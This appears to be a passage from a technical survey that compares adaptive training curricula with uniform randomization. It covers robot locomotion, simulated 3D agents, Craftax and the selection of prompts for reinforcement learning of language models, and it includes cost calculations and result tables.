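*Beyond Discrete Environments* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares seven methods on six tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The terrain stays the same, and the teacher sets gravity and the gear ratio of the motors, each within 30% of its normal value. In a swimming task, it sets the fluid's viscosity instead of gravity. The students learn with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses old experience more than PPO does. Each method has five runs of 5.76 million steps on each task.

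The scores below are averages over the six tasks, where 1.0 is the best method's score on the unmodified task. The swimming task increases viscosity instead of gravity.

| Test conditions | Uniform randomization | Robust PLR | ACCEL | PAIRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gear ratio −22% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Gear ratio −45%, gravity +11% | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Gear ratio −45%, gravity +33% | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

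ACCEL's lead over uniform randomization grows from 0.02 to 0.09 as the test conditions differ more from those in training. PAIRED scores below uniform randomization in 17 of the 18 combinations of task and test. Both findings fit the quadruped results, where ACCEL's benefit over simple randomization was also clearer on held-out terrain. Chang and colleagues write that they had expected larger gains. They don't report how much these scores vary between runs, so the smallest gaps may be noise.

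They also report that robustness took 5.76 times the original number of environment interactions. This probably compares their 5.76 million steps with the usual one million for these tasks. Uniform randomization also used 5.76 million steps, so the factor measures the extra interactions used to train on varied physics, not any added by an adversarial curriculum.

No method's levels, including ACCEL's, showed a visible trend over training. Chang and colleagues suggest that the limit of the student's ability may not move steadily in these tasks, or that the methods fail to build a meaningful curriculum. Either way, ACCEL's lead here doesn't seem to come from training on easy levels before hard ones.

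### Learning progress and other recent locomotion curricula

Some teachers select tasks by the student's improvement rather than by estimated regret. Li, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, define learning progress as the change in a task's average reward between two consecutive evaluations, and they sample tasks with more progress more often. The rewards come from ordinary training episodes, so scoring tasks requires no extra steps. They trained ANYmal D, another quadruped, on 600 tasks that combine target speeds, turning rates, terrain types and difficulties. The curriculum reached about 80% success within 1,500 training iterations. The alternatives included uniform sampling and PLR, and most had not reached that level after 3,000 iterations.

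Here, too, the benefit of starting with easy tasks is hard to separate from the benefit of curation, because Li and colleagues have no baseline that samples at random from easy tasks. In a simpler test on flat ground, the teacher began with the lowest speeds because progress is fastest there, while uniform sampling kept selecting speeds at which the robot always fell. Li and colleagues also measure success in simulation on the training tasks. When Gilewicz and colleagues used learning progress in ACCEL, their version had the highest average on Go1's random levels but did worse than ordinary ACCEL on the held-out suite for every robot. Their version ranks a changing buffer of levels instead of sampling from a fixed list, so this is only an indirect test of the original method.

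Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Automatic Curriculum Learning for Legged Locomotion on Unstructured Terrain*, train a network to predict which routes across a map the robot will fail on, then choose routes of moderate difficulty. On the hardest versions of four obstacle types, their method averaged 84% success after 50,000 epochs, compared with 66% for a hand-designed curriculum and 0% for random routes. But the hand-designed curriculum had averaged 86.5% after 5,000 epochs before getting worse, apparently because it overfitted to its fixed routes. For those routes alone, a tenth of the training would have been enough. When the robot had to climb platforms from many directions, the automatic method reached 98% and the hand-designed curriculum 59%. The hand-designed curriculum did better on parkour obstacles, which require a specific manoeuvre that the automatic search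 rarely found.

*Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues, 2026), from the robot maker ANYbotics, provides the fairest test of adding adaptive selection of training conditions to a curriculum that starts easy. Every method used the standard terrain curriculum, and the adaptive part began only once that curriculum had reached its highest level. All methods had 590 million training steps, with six runs each. The paper's own method, a safety-based teacher, favours conditions in which a second network predicts unsafe events, such as severe tilting or a leg hitting the ground. On a test weighted towards difficult terrain, success was 91.2% with the terrain curriculum alone, 92.3% with PLR, 93.8% with learning progress and 95.2% with the safety-based teacher. PLR's one-point gain is well within the variation between its runs.

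A difference of a few points in simulation can matter more on a physical robot. In hardware trials, ANYmal D hit its lower leg in 26% of crossings of a raised step after training with the terrain curriculum alone, 29% with learning progress and 11% with the safety-based teacher. On a production stair-climbing robot, the number of trials with such a collision fell from 33 of 50 to none. Ovinnikov and colleagues also counted foot scuffs, which the safety measure does not include. On the raised step, scuffs with the safety-based teacher were about as frequent as with the terrain curriculum alone and twice as frequent as with learning progress.

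## Results in large training runs for general agents

Most of the students discussed so far had small networks and trained on one GPU for a few hours. OpenAI and DeepMind have used adaptive curricula in runs that took thousands of times more compute, and fast simulators now let academic groups train for billions of steps. These runs help show whether searching for levels becomes more worthwhile as the level space, the network and the training budget grow.

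### Why scale could favour either method

Let q be the share of random levels that are useful to the current student, which may be small in a large level space. Uniform randomization spends a fraction q of its steps on useful levels. A teacher that tests each random level for s steps has to test 1/q levels, on average, to find a useful one. If the student then trains on that level for t steps, it spends t / (t + s/q) of all its steps on useful levels. Dividing by q gives the teacher's advantage over uniform randomization:

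advantage = t / (qt + s).

Suppose that testing a level takes 20 attempts and the student then trains on each useful level for 105. If 1% of random levels are useful, the teacher provides 5 times as much useful practice as uniform randomization for the same amount of simulation. If half are useful, the factor falls to 1.4, and above 81% uniform randomization does better. However rare useful levels are, the factor can't exceed the ratio of training attempts to testing attempts, which is 5.25 here. A vast level space therefore favours the teacher, but only if the student gets plenty of training out of each level. The calculation is biased towards the teacher because it assumes that the student learns as much from its last attempt at a level as from its first, and that it learns nothing from rejected levels.

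Scale can also help uniform randomization. A more capable network may learn from more kinds of level at once, which raises q. Large batches make the training signal steadier. If 1% of levels are useful, a batch of 32 contains no useful level 72% of the time, while a batch of 1,024 contains about ten. In that case, 99% of simulation is still on levels that aren't useful, but nearly every large-batch update includes some useful ones.

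### OpenAI's robot hand

OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) introduced automatic domain randomization (ADR), which widens the training distribution as the student improves. Training starts in a single simulated environment that matches measurements of the physical robot. Each parameter, such as friction or the size of the cube, has a lower and an upper limit, which start out equal. From time to time the program sets one parameter to one of its limits, draws the others at random, and counts the student's successes. The limit moves outwards if the average over enough attempts is above a threshold, and moves back if the average is below a second, lower threshold. The student also trains on these attempts, so ADR doesn't run any simulations just for scoring.

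OpenAI's main run used 64 GPUs and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each. Over several months, it collected about 13,000 years of simulated experience. OpenAI compared automatic domain randomization (ADR) with hand-tuned randomization in shorter runs, at a quarter of the usual scale.

In one comparison, the hand had to turn a block to a series of up to 50 target positions. Both policies trained for about 13.8 days with the same settings. On the physical robot, the ADR policy averaged 13.3 successes in a row and the policy with hand-tuned ranges averaged 2.7. On the Rubik's cube, after two weeks of training, the averages were 3.8 and 1.8, and neither policy got halfway through a scramble. Each average comes from ten attempts by one trained policy, so another training run might have given a different gap.

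The hand-tuned ranges were also out of date. They came from an earlier project, and both the robot and the simulator had since changed. A policy that averaged 18.8 successes in that project averaged only 4.0 when OpenAI retested it. Judging by the reported entropies, ADR's ranges were at least 1.6 times as wide on average as the hand-tuned ones. The test therefore compares a broad distribution with a narrow, outdated one, and ADR might have won even if adapting to the student had no benefit of its own.

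A second experiment comes closer to testing adaptation. OpenAI took the ranges that ADR had reached at four points, fixed them, and trained policies from scratch on each. With equal training time, the policy with expanding ranges learned much faster than all four, and the wider the fixed ranges, the slower the learning. This resembles the result on legged robots, where full-range randomization wasted much of the training on terrain that was too hard. The four controls don't include a random mix of narrow and wide ranges, which did nearly as well as ACCEL on some of those robots, so it is unclear whether the ranges had to follow the policy's progress or whether including enough easy levels would have been enough.

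### DeepMind's XLand agents

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents in XLand, a simulated 3D world for one or more players. A task combines a landscape, a goal for each player, and the policies of the other players. One task might reward the agent for holding a purple sphere, while another is a game of hide and seek.

The teacher proposes random tasks and filters them. It runs the student and a policy that acts at random for ten episodes each, then accepts the task if three conditions hold:

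1. The student rarely gets a high score.
2. The student usually beats the random policy.
3. The random policy does badly.

Testing one proposal takes 20 episodes of 900 steps each, or 18,000 steps. About eight agents train in parallel, each with its own filter thresholds, and weaker agents periodically copy the weights and settings of stronger ones.

In the main ablation, each agent trained for 20 billion steps on eight TPUs, Google's AI chips. At the reported speed of 50,000 steps a second, that takes 4.6 days. Removing the filter lowered the score by about 65%, more than removing either of the other two components tested. The score is the 10th percentile across test tasks, so an agent does at least that well on 90% of them. This makes it more sensitive than an average to tasks the agent does badly on. In a separate test, new agents trained with neither the filter nor a special reward for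 exploration learned no meaningful behaviour.

Uniform sampling did far worse here than in the mazes. But the 20 billion steps appear to exclude the filter's test episodes, so the agents with a filter probably used more simulation in total. The proposal distribution also contains many tasks that a new agent can't score on at all, and Stooke and colleagues didn't test random sampling from an easier distribution in this ablation.

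### The Adaptive Agent

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team extended XLand with hidden rules, such as one that combines two objects into a third when they touch. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), the student gets up to six trials on each training task and has to learn the rules during them using its memory, without updating its weights. The largest single-player run trained a network of 353 million parameters for 100 billion steps. It took five weeks on 64 TPUs, including a week to train a smaller agent that guided the large one early in its training.

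The team compared uniform sampling from a pool of tasks with two curricula. The first, no-op filtering, is the earlier filter with a comparison policy that does nothing. The student and the comparison policy each make ten single-trial attempts at a proposed task. If the task is accepted, the student trains on it for 30 episodes, which average 3.5 trials each. These are the 20 test attempts and 105 training attempts in the example above. The second curriculum, robust PLR, scores tasks by the average error in the student's value predictions.

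Both curricula strongly outperformed uniform sampling, and PLR did best, especially when the student had many trials to adapt. The team published these results as curves, with one training run per method, and reported little variation between runs.

Both methods also kept their lead when the team plotted scores against computation, with no-op filtering slightly ahead early in training and PLR ahead later. This is stronger evidence for a curriculum than the XLand ablation because the computation included testing tasks. In JaxUED's mazes, robust PLR had no such advantage once the budget included its scoring rollouts.

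One reason may be that the Adaptive Agent reuses each task so heavily. Its replay rate is 0.2, which in the earlier maze experiments would have meant simulating five batches for every update. Here PLR tests a new task only once but trains for 30 trials each time it replays one. If a test is one episode, scoring adds about 14 trials to every 30 trials of training, so total simulation is about 1.5 times the training simulation instead of five times. The comparison doesn't count the search over 18 combinations that the team used to choose these settings.

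Each scoring rollout can also require more compute when the network is larger. The team estimated the arithmetic operations per step for networks of different sizes. The last two columns show the earlier cost model's results using these estimates, measured in operations instead of time.

| Network parameters | Choosing an action (billions) | Learning from a step (billions) | Rollout share (f) | Relative computation with three batches per update |
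|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 million | 0.7 | 1.1 | 39% | 1.8 |
| 76 million | 2.6 | 1.4 | 65% | 2.3 |
| 533 million | 27.4 | 4.4 | 86% | 2.7 |

The trend may not hold in other setups. The team suspects that its hardware was inefficient at choosing actions, because it processed them one step at a time, while learning used sequences of 80 steps. Better software could lower the rollout share for large networks.

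Capable networks also seem to benefit from a broader range of tasks. Expanding the pool from 200 million tasks to 25 billion raised test scores, and the larger of two networks gained more. However, all of these runs used no-op filtering, so they don't show how much the larger pool would have helped with uniform sampling.

### Choosing among random levels in Kinetix and Craftax

Researchers outside large companies can now make similar comparisons using simulators that run many environments at once. Two widely used ones are Kinetix, which generates physics-based control tasks, and Craftax, the survival game in which Monette and colleagues tested their teacher.

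In preliminary experiments for *Kinetix* (2024), the older curricula PLR and ACCEL gave no improvement over uniform randomization, even though the level space is large and varied. *Kinetix* used SFL instead, which works in this environment because every task is deterministic and ends in success or failure.

In Craftax, the student gathers resources, crafts tools and descends through increasingly dangerous floors, earning between 1 and 8 points for each of 67 achievements. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, gave several methods 2 billion environment steps and eight training runs each. Uniform randomization, with a new random world in every episode, reached an average return of 41.59. PLR, SFL and random sampling from a reused stock of worlds did no better. SFL's scoring rollouts counted towards its 2 billion steps, so its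 student had fewer updates.

In Craftax, these teachers can choose only the random seed, which determines the terrain but not the rules, the starting equipment or the order in which the student has to learn skills. The number of possible levels is enormous, but most of the differences among them don't affect what is holding the student back. For example, a student that never survives long enough to reach the second underground floor can't practise fighting there, however the trees and water are arranged.

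### Levels written by a language model

Mitsides and colleagues' method, Dreaming in Code (DiCode), uses a language model as the teacher. The model writes new levels as Python programs that run in the normal game engine. It can place resources nearby, give the student better equipment, weaken the enemies or start the student on a deeper floor.

1. The program picks an earlier level that the student solves at least half the time, favouring levels with high learnability. It skips any level that already has an easier or moderately difficult descendant.
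2. The language model receives a description of this level and the student's success rates, then describes a new level.
3. The language model turns the description into code.
4. A short trial run removes programs that don't work, and the rest join the training batch.

The student always spends 20% of its simulation on the ordinary game. It divides the rest between new levels and old ones, which it replays according to learnability.

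With the same 2 billion steps, DiCode reached an average return of 48.55 on ordinary Craftax worlds, 17% above uniform randomization. Its students reached the second underground floor in 32% of episodes, compared with 9% for the best alternative. They defeated a gnome warrior in 15% of episodes, while students trained with the other methods almost never did.

Most of this gain depended on information about the student. When the language model wrote levels without seeing the student's results or the earlier level, the return was 41.12, no better than uniform randomization. When it could change only a level's goal, not its world or rules, the return was 42.82. The main runs used a language model with 235 billion parameters. Smaller models did worse, with returns of 45.88 at 80 billion parameters and 44.38 at 30 billion.

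The extra cost is much larger than the equal step counts suggest. Mitsides and colleagues timed both methods on the same type of GPU.

| Part of the run | Uniform randomization (hours) | DiCode (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 9 | 15.9 |
| Compiling new levels | – | 14.4 |
| Waiting for the language model | – | 1.9 |
| Total | 9 | 32.2 |

Compilation takes a long time because the simulator has to translate every new program into GPU code. Uniform randomization compiles only once, and the 9 hours include that step. Training is slower because the levels in a batch follow different rules.

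The language model used far more compute than the 1.9 hours of waiting suggest. It generated levels for 23.7 hours on a separate server with four GPUs, mostly while the student was training. If that server did nothing else, generation took another 95 GPU-hours. Adding the 32 hours of training gives about 127 GPU-hours, compared with 9 for uniform randomization, although the GPUs were of two different types. A run yields roughly 530 working levels, so each takes about 11 minutes of GPU time to generate.

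### A curriculum without a language model

*Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the language model with rules based on knowledge of Craftax. The system starts with 147 practice tasks, such as making a particular tool or reaching a particular floor. It records the progress students have made by the end of a training session and uses it to set up later practice, so a student can begin with equipment it earned earlier. The system makes tasks easier or harder depending on how well the student does, and selects them partly by learnability. The student also keeps practising the ordinary game, which is the "anchor" in the name.

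All the success rates come from normal training rollouts, so scoring needs no extra simulation. The method doesn't use a language model either, but someone has to write down the game's recipes, floors and prerequisites, and would have to do the same for a new domain.

| Environment steps | Uniform randomization | Anchor-and-Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 billion | 36.6 ± 1.4 | 38.7 ± 2.3 |
| 2.0 billion | 41.9 ± 1.0 | 46.7 ± 0.6 |

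These figures are average returns with the standard deviation across three training runs. The gap is 1.3 standard errors at 1 billion steps and about seven at 2 billion, where another three runs of the curriculum averaged 46.1. The curriculum's advantage grew with the training budget over this range, perhaps because agents early in training can learn enough from the ordinary game. The deepest floors remained unsolved.

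It is less clear which part of the curriculum produced the gain. Fixing the difficulty or removing the inherited progress alone made little difference to the average return. Doing both lowered it to 45.1, still 3.2 points above uniform randomization, though with a standard deviation of 2.8. None of these tests replaced the teacher's choices with random draws from the same 147 tasks. Some of the gain may come from the quality of the task list, and choosing from it at random could provide that part without adapting to the student.

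The baseline results also allow a rough comparison at equal training time. Doubling the steps raised the return under uniform randomization by 5.3 points. If each doubling added as much, uniform randomization would need about 2.5 times as many steps to close DiCode's 7-point lead, and it could run 3.6 times as many in the 32 hours that DiCode takes. DiCode's advantage at equal steps may therefore disappear at equal time. This estimate can't settle the question, because progress under uniform randomization may slow down before the gap closes, particularly on skills that students almost never get to practise.

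Zhu and colleagues also found that a badly designed curriculum can block useful practice without lowering the average return. They used a 14-billion-parameter language model to write levels, then added rules, including a ban on practising a skill before the student had mastered its prerequisites. Students rarely entered the mines often enough to count as having mastered that step, so 27 of the 67 achievements stayed locked. The average return was 43.9 without the rules and 44.0 with them, but success against the gnome warrior fell from 15% to 2%. Removing only the rule against starting on deeper floors restored the lost skills in all three runs.

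### What the teachers measured

None of these large runs used true regret. The closest is PLR in the Adaptive Agent, which uses prediction error as a proxy for it. ADR and the XLand filter use thresholds to keep tasks within a range of difficulty, and the newer Craftax systems use learnability.

| Method | What the teacher measured | Budget held equal | Result compared with uniform randomization |
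|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | Number of successes | Wall-clock time | Learned faster than with any of four fixed distributions |
| XLand filter | Student's scores against a random policy | Training steps | Score fell by about 65% without the filter |
| Adaptive Agent, no-op filtering | Student's scores against a policy that does nothing | Training steps, and computation | Much better |
| Adaptive Agent, PLR | Prediction error | Training steps, and computation | Much better |
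| PLR in Craftax | MaxMC | Environment steps | No better |
| SFL in Craftax | Learnability | Environment steps | No better |
| DiCode | Learnability | Environment steps | 7.0 points higher |
| Anchor-and-Harvest | Learnability | Environment steps | 4.8 points higher |

The methods that did well could either reject many unsuitable tasks or change what the student practised. The same general method, PLR, was worthwhile in some level spaces and useless in others. The results also depend on how well random sampling already works. Students learned slowly with uniform sampling in XLand, but in Craftax it was already the strongest of the standard methods.

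Using simpler measures than regret affects safety as well as compute. A difficulty filter can reject a level that the student almost always fails, even if a better policy would succeed, and learnability is zero on a level that the student never solves. Regret would be high in both cases, so a regret-maximizing teacher would keep returning to such levels. The minimax regret guarantee therefore does not cover agents trained with these simpler measures, however much the curriculum improved their scores.

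## Choosing training tasks for language models

Developers of language models face the same choice between random and selected levels. After a model has learned to predict text, they often train it further using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers to tasks such as solving maths problems with known answers or writing code that must pass tests. The student is the language model, and a level is one task, given to the model as text called a prompt. A rollout is one complete answer, which can run to thousands of words of reasoning and usually earns a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong.

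Uniform randomization here means drawing prompts at random from a fixed pool. It wastes a lot of computation once the model is good at most of the pool, and the waste is easy to calculate for the most common family of training algorithms.

### Groups of answers that teach nothing

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) replaces PPO's value function with a comparison among answers to the same prompt. The model writes G answers, and each one gets an advantage, which Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, define as

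Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + δ).

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If six of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0. The group then contributes nothing to the gradient (the direction in which the update moves the weights), even though its answers took just as much computation to generate.

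If the model solves a task with probability p, and its answers are independent, the chance of a wasted group is

w = p^G + (1 − p)^G.

A developer can keep generating groups until the batch contains only useful ones. If each group has probability w of not being useful, getting a useful one takes one group, plus a second with probability w, a third with probability w², and so on, for an average of 1/(1 − w) groups.

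| Success rate p | Wasted, G = 8 | Groups per useful group | Wasted, G = 16 | Groups per useful group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 1.01 | 0.003% | 1.00 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 43% | 1.76 | 19% | 1.23 |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 92% | 12.9 | 85% | 6.7 |

Larger groups don't reduce the number of answers needed for the easiest tasks. At p = 0.99, getting a useful group takes about 104 answers with G = 8 and 108 with G = 16, because only about 1 in 100 answers is wrong with either group size.

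Average accuracy is a poor guide to how many groups are wasted because every attempt gets the same result. If the model solves half the pool 50% of the time and the other half 99% of the time, its average success rate is 0.745. Using that average with G = 8 gives an estimate of 9% wasted groups, but the true figure is 47%. Logging the share of groups with mixed results is safer.

The formula is closely related to learnability. With G = 2, the chance of a mixed group is 2p(1 − p), which is twice the learnability. With larger groups, any middling success rate almost always gives a mixed group, so avoiding waste only requires avoiding tasks with success rates near 0 or 1. Whether a task at p = 0.5 is better than one at p = 0.8 depends on how the algorithm weights the groups. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, prove under simplifying assumptions that the improvement from one update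 has an upper limit proportional to learnability. This holds for PPO and for group-based methods that don't divide by σ. GRPO divides by σ, which removes this dependence, though Foster and colleagues note that several replications worked better without the division. The upper limit also doesn't guarantee that a highly learnable task will improve the model.

### Generating first and discarding afterwards

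DAPO, a popular extension of GRPO, includes a step called dynamic sampling, which discards groups with identical rewards and draws more prompts until the batch is full. Every group in the batch then provides a learning signal, but if a fraction w of groups is discarded, filling the batch takes 1/(1 − w) times as much generation on average.

LILO draws four times as many prompts as it needs, generates eight answers to each, and trains on the quarter of the prompts with the highest learnability. In the PPO and GRPO experiments, it reuses those eight answers for training, so it generates about four times as many answers per update as uniform sampling. VinePPO, a variant of PPO that estimates values from extra rollouts, already generates hundreds of answers per problem, so choosing prompts this way adds little to the total.

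The table shows test accuracy in percent for models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The last three columns show what LILO needed to match uniform sampling's best accuracy, where 1.0 is what uniform sampling used. The figures for answers and time are estimates from the reported timings and settings.

| Algorithm and training set | Uniform | LILO | Updates | Answers generated | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
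| PPO, MATH | 19.1 | 21.8 | 0.40 | 1.6 | 0.51 |
| PPO, GSM8K | 51.1 | 53.2 | 0.53 | 2.1 | 0.67 |
| VinePPO, MATH | 22.8 | 24.9 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| VinePPO, GSM8K | 53.2 | 55.9 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| GRPO, ORZ57K | 35.5 | 37.1 | 0.67 | 2.7 | – |

LILO needs fewer updates in all five rows, but more generated answers in three of them. It still saves time with PPO because, in that code, generating answers took only 20 of the 220 seconds in each round of training. In large runs, generating answers can use most of the compute. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), 64 of 80 GPUs generated answers and 16 updated the network. If both groups of GPUs were fully busy, the rollout share f would be 80%, and generating four times as many answers would make each update take 3.4 times as much compute. The run would then use more compute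 overall, even with 2.5 times fewer updates, as in the first row.

Foster and colleagues reply that LILO levels off at a higher accuracy than the baseline, so no amount of extra sampling would let the baseline catch up. Their PPO runs lasted about 1,000 updates on MATH and 650 on GSM8K. Much longer runs are needed to tell whether LILO reaches a higher final accuracy or only improves faster early in training.

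### Predicting difficulty before generating

The alternative to discarding groups is to predict which ones will be mixed before generating them. *ThinkPrior* (2026) describes several such predictors. GRESO uses past rewards to skip prompts that keep producing identical results, but keeps some chance of retrying them. MoPPS maintains a probability distribution over each prompt's success rate and updates it after every group. GPS shares predictions across prompts. *ThinkPrior* itself adds information from outside the run for the start, when there is no history yet.

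If every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, a model that gets eight out of eight answers to a prompt right has a 9/17, or 53%, chance of getting the next eight all right. After 16 out of 16, the chance is 17/25, or 68%. A predictor that banned a prompt after one perfect group would therefore throw away many useful groups. In practice, the model also improves between visits, which makes another perfect group more likely.

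Other methods change the number of answers generated per prompt. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) describes a method that generates answers in stages and stops at the first stage with a correct one, which leaves more attempts for hard tasks. If every answer so far is wrong, the method replaces one with a correct answer that the model gave to the same prompt earlier in training, so the group contains both correct and incorrect answers.

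Most of these methods are meant to save computation, and *MaPP* (2026) criticizes sample-and-discard methods for wasting it. A prediction rule can be very simple. Khatri and colleagues track each prompt's pass rate and permanently remove the prompt once the rate reaches 0.9. This rule requires no extra answers, and it is one of the few forms of data selection that researchers have compared with uniform sampling in very large runs.

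### Does selection raise the ceiling or only the speed?

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours finding out which training choices still matter as the budget grows. They describe each run by a curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R(C) is the pass rate on test problems after compute C, R₀ is its starting value, and A is its ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A change that raises A makes a better model possible, while one that affects only B or C_mid changes how much compute the model needs to approach the same ceiling.

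The initial test of each choice used 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, a model with 8 billion parameters and a pool of 53,000 maths problems, with 16 answers per prompt. Removing prompts with a pass rate of 0.9 or more gave a higher fitted ceiling than sampling the whole pool uniformly. Dropping groups of answers with identical rewards from the batch, without replacing them, also raised the ceiling. This second filter requires no extra answers, unlike DAPO's resampling, and it keeps those groups from diluting the average.

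Khatri and colleagues then combined the best choices into one recipe and reversed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most versions reached about the same performance ceiling, and three repeats of the full recipe suggest that differences below 0.02 are noise. The versions differed mostly in how quickly they improved. The team concludes that the curriculum, along with several other choices, mainly affects efficiency.

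The longer runs deserve more weight, since a ceiling fitted to a short run is an extrapolation. But they don't isolate the effect of selection, because a version without one filter still has the other, and the two may have overlapping effects. The experiment also can't detect a benefit on rare, difficult tasks, because the test problems come from the same pool as the training problems and the score is an average. The methods differed on such tasks in the robot-navigation experiments of Rutherford and colleagues.

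A large budget can also leave less to filter, because it favours more answers per prompt. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 GPU-hours to study how to divide a budget among prompts, answers per prompt and updates. The best number of answers per prompt rose with the budget and then levelled off. On a set of fairly easy problems, with 32 prompts per batch, it levelled off at 512, although they tested up to 2,048. In groups of 512, a task with a success rate of p = 0.99 gives identical rewards only 0.6% of the time, so filtering would remove few groups, but the developer still has to generate 512 answers to each easy question.

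### Environments that adjust their own difficulty

Filtering can't add tasks to the pool, and a good model eventually masters nearly all of them. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with 400 hand-written programs, each of which generates as many problems as the developer wants at an adjustable difficulty. In the sorting environment, for example, a higher difficulty means a longer list.

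1. Every environment starts at difficulty 0.
2. The program draws each problem at random from the current range of difficulties.
3. When the model has made enough attempts at the top difficulty and at least 90% were right, the top rises by one.
4. Once the range is wider than a set limit, the lowest difficulty drops out.

This method resembles the terrain curriculum for legged robots. The program measures only the accuracy of answers the model gives during training, so the curriculum needs no extra rollouts to score tasks.

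RLVE's main result starts from a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of training on 136,000 problems. Training with RLVE for about 1,100 GPU-hours raised its average over six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 points, while another 3,600 GPU-hours on the old problems raised it by 0.49. The gain per GPU-hour is large, but the experiment compares new problems with ones on which the model had stopped improving, and random sampling of the new environments might have produced most of the gain.

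To test adaptation separately, Zeng and colleagues trained four models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 256 of the environments, either with adaptive difficulty or with a fixed range from 0 to 20. All four did better on held-out environments with adaptive difficulty. By update 400, the adaptive runs had reached top difficulties between 0 and 12 depending on the environment, so the fixed range included many problems that were far too hard. The gap was much smaller when they trained on a single environment whose test problems matched the fixed range. As with the robots, a fixed but easier mixture would have been a stronger baseline, though Zeng and colleagues argue that nobody could tune one by hand for hundreds of environments.

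Comparing the two versions at equal numbers of updates probably understates how much compute the adaptive curriculum saves. Both versions used DAPO's resampling, and the fixed range produced fewer mixed groups, so it had to generate more answers for each update. Here the adaptive curriculum uses less compute per update than random sampling, whereas robust PLR in mazes uses more. The added burden is in building the environments, which Zeng and colleagues say takes substantial human effort.

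### An explicit regret score

Accuracy thresholds and learnability aren't regret. Faro, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, use a score that they do call regret. For a problem with n answers, of which s are right, it is

ρ = 1 − s/n if s ≥ 1, and 0 if s = 0.

The first term stands for the best possible return. If the model has solved the problem at least once, a better model could presumably solve it every time. The rest of the method resembles ACCEL. A level is a combination of generator settings, and a buffer stores levels with their average scores. Each batch mixes high-scoring levels, copies of them with small random changes, and entirely random levels.

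The score uses only answers that GRPO generates anyway. But the student also trains on the new and random levels, as in the original PLR, so the proof for robust PLR doesn't apply.

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) treats regret and learnability as serving the same purpose in building environments, but the two scores favour different tasks. For a task with success rate p and n answers, the expected value of ρ is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − p. With eight answers, it is highest at a success rate of about 26%, while learnability peaks at 50%. With 64 answers, the peak for ρ falls to about 6%. More answers thus bring ρ closer to true regret and shift training towards tasks the model rarely solves. A task the model fails every time still scores 0, even if a better model would succeed.

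Faro and colleagues report that their method outperformed fixed pools, uniform randomization over the generator's settings, and adaptive sampling on five puzzle, maths and graph tasks, using models from three families. The gap was widest in long runs. On a task called DICE, their method reached 71.8, against a baseline score of 33.3, and kept improving after the baselines had levelled off. This is compatible with the finding that selection mostly affects speed, because Khatri and colleagues chose from a fixed set of problems, while this method keeps making new ones. The evaluation averages success over held-out levels, so it doesn't directly measure performance on the worst ones.

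### Language models as task designers

RLVE and Frontier Learning use simple rules to set the difficulty. A language model can also set it, and can first read about the student's mistakes. In *From Trainee to Trainer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the student, a model with 4 billion parameters, designs its own training. It learns to plan paths for several agents on a grid with holes, without collisions. After each round of training, it reads a summary of its failures and changes the settings of the task generator. For each map size, it chooses that size's share of the training tasks, the density of holes, and the share of tasks in which an agent has to wait for another.

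The students trained on tasks with two agents, and the tests used more. The table shows the percentage of valid plans.

| Training settings | 3 agents | 4 agents | 5 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random configuration, kept throughout | 40.4 | 26.7 | 15.1 |
| Designed by the untrained model | 45.2 | 27.6 | 16.0 |
| Designed by the current student | 51.7 | 33.1 | 18.7 |
| Same, with full training details in the prompt | 38.8 | 24.8 | 14.2 |

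Running the designer takes very little compute, because it writes only one new configuration per round, while each pass through the round's 4,000 tasks takes 32,000 answers. Finding a prompt that works takes more. Chen and colleagues tried six versions of the information given to the designer, and adding details such as the learning algorithm and its settings was enough to make the designer do worse than the random configuration (last row). They also chose among the six versions by comparing scores on the evaluation benchmarks, which probably makes the chosen version look better than it is.

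The baseline is also weak because it keeps a single random configuration for the whole run, whereas uniform randomization would keep drawing new ones. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the 11-point gain with three agents would have come from varying the configuration alone.

Some of the less successful designers focused on making the shares add up to 1 or stayed near the default settings. Others routinely gave larger maps more holes, regardless of the failure data, or rewrote settings that already worked. One gave more weight to its own earlier summary than to the new results. The best designer cut the largest maps to 3% of the training tasks because the student was learning little from them. This makes sense for fast learning, but a regret-maximizing teacher might increase their share instead.

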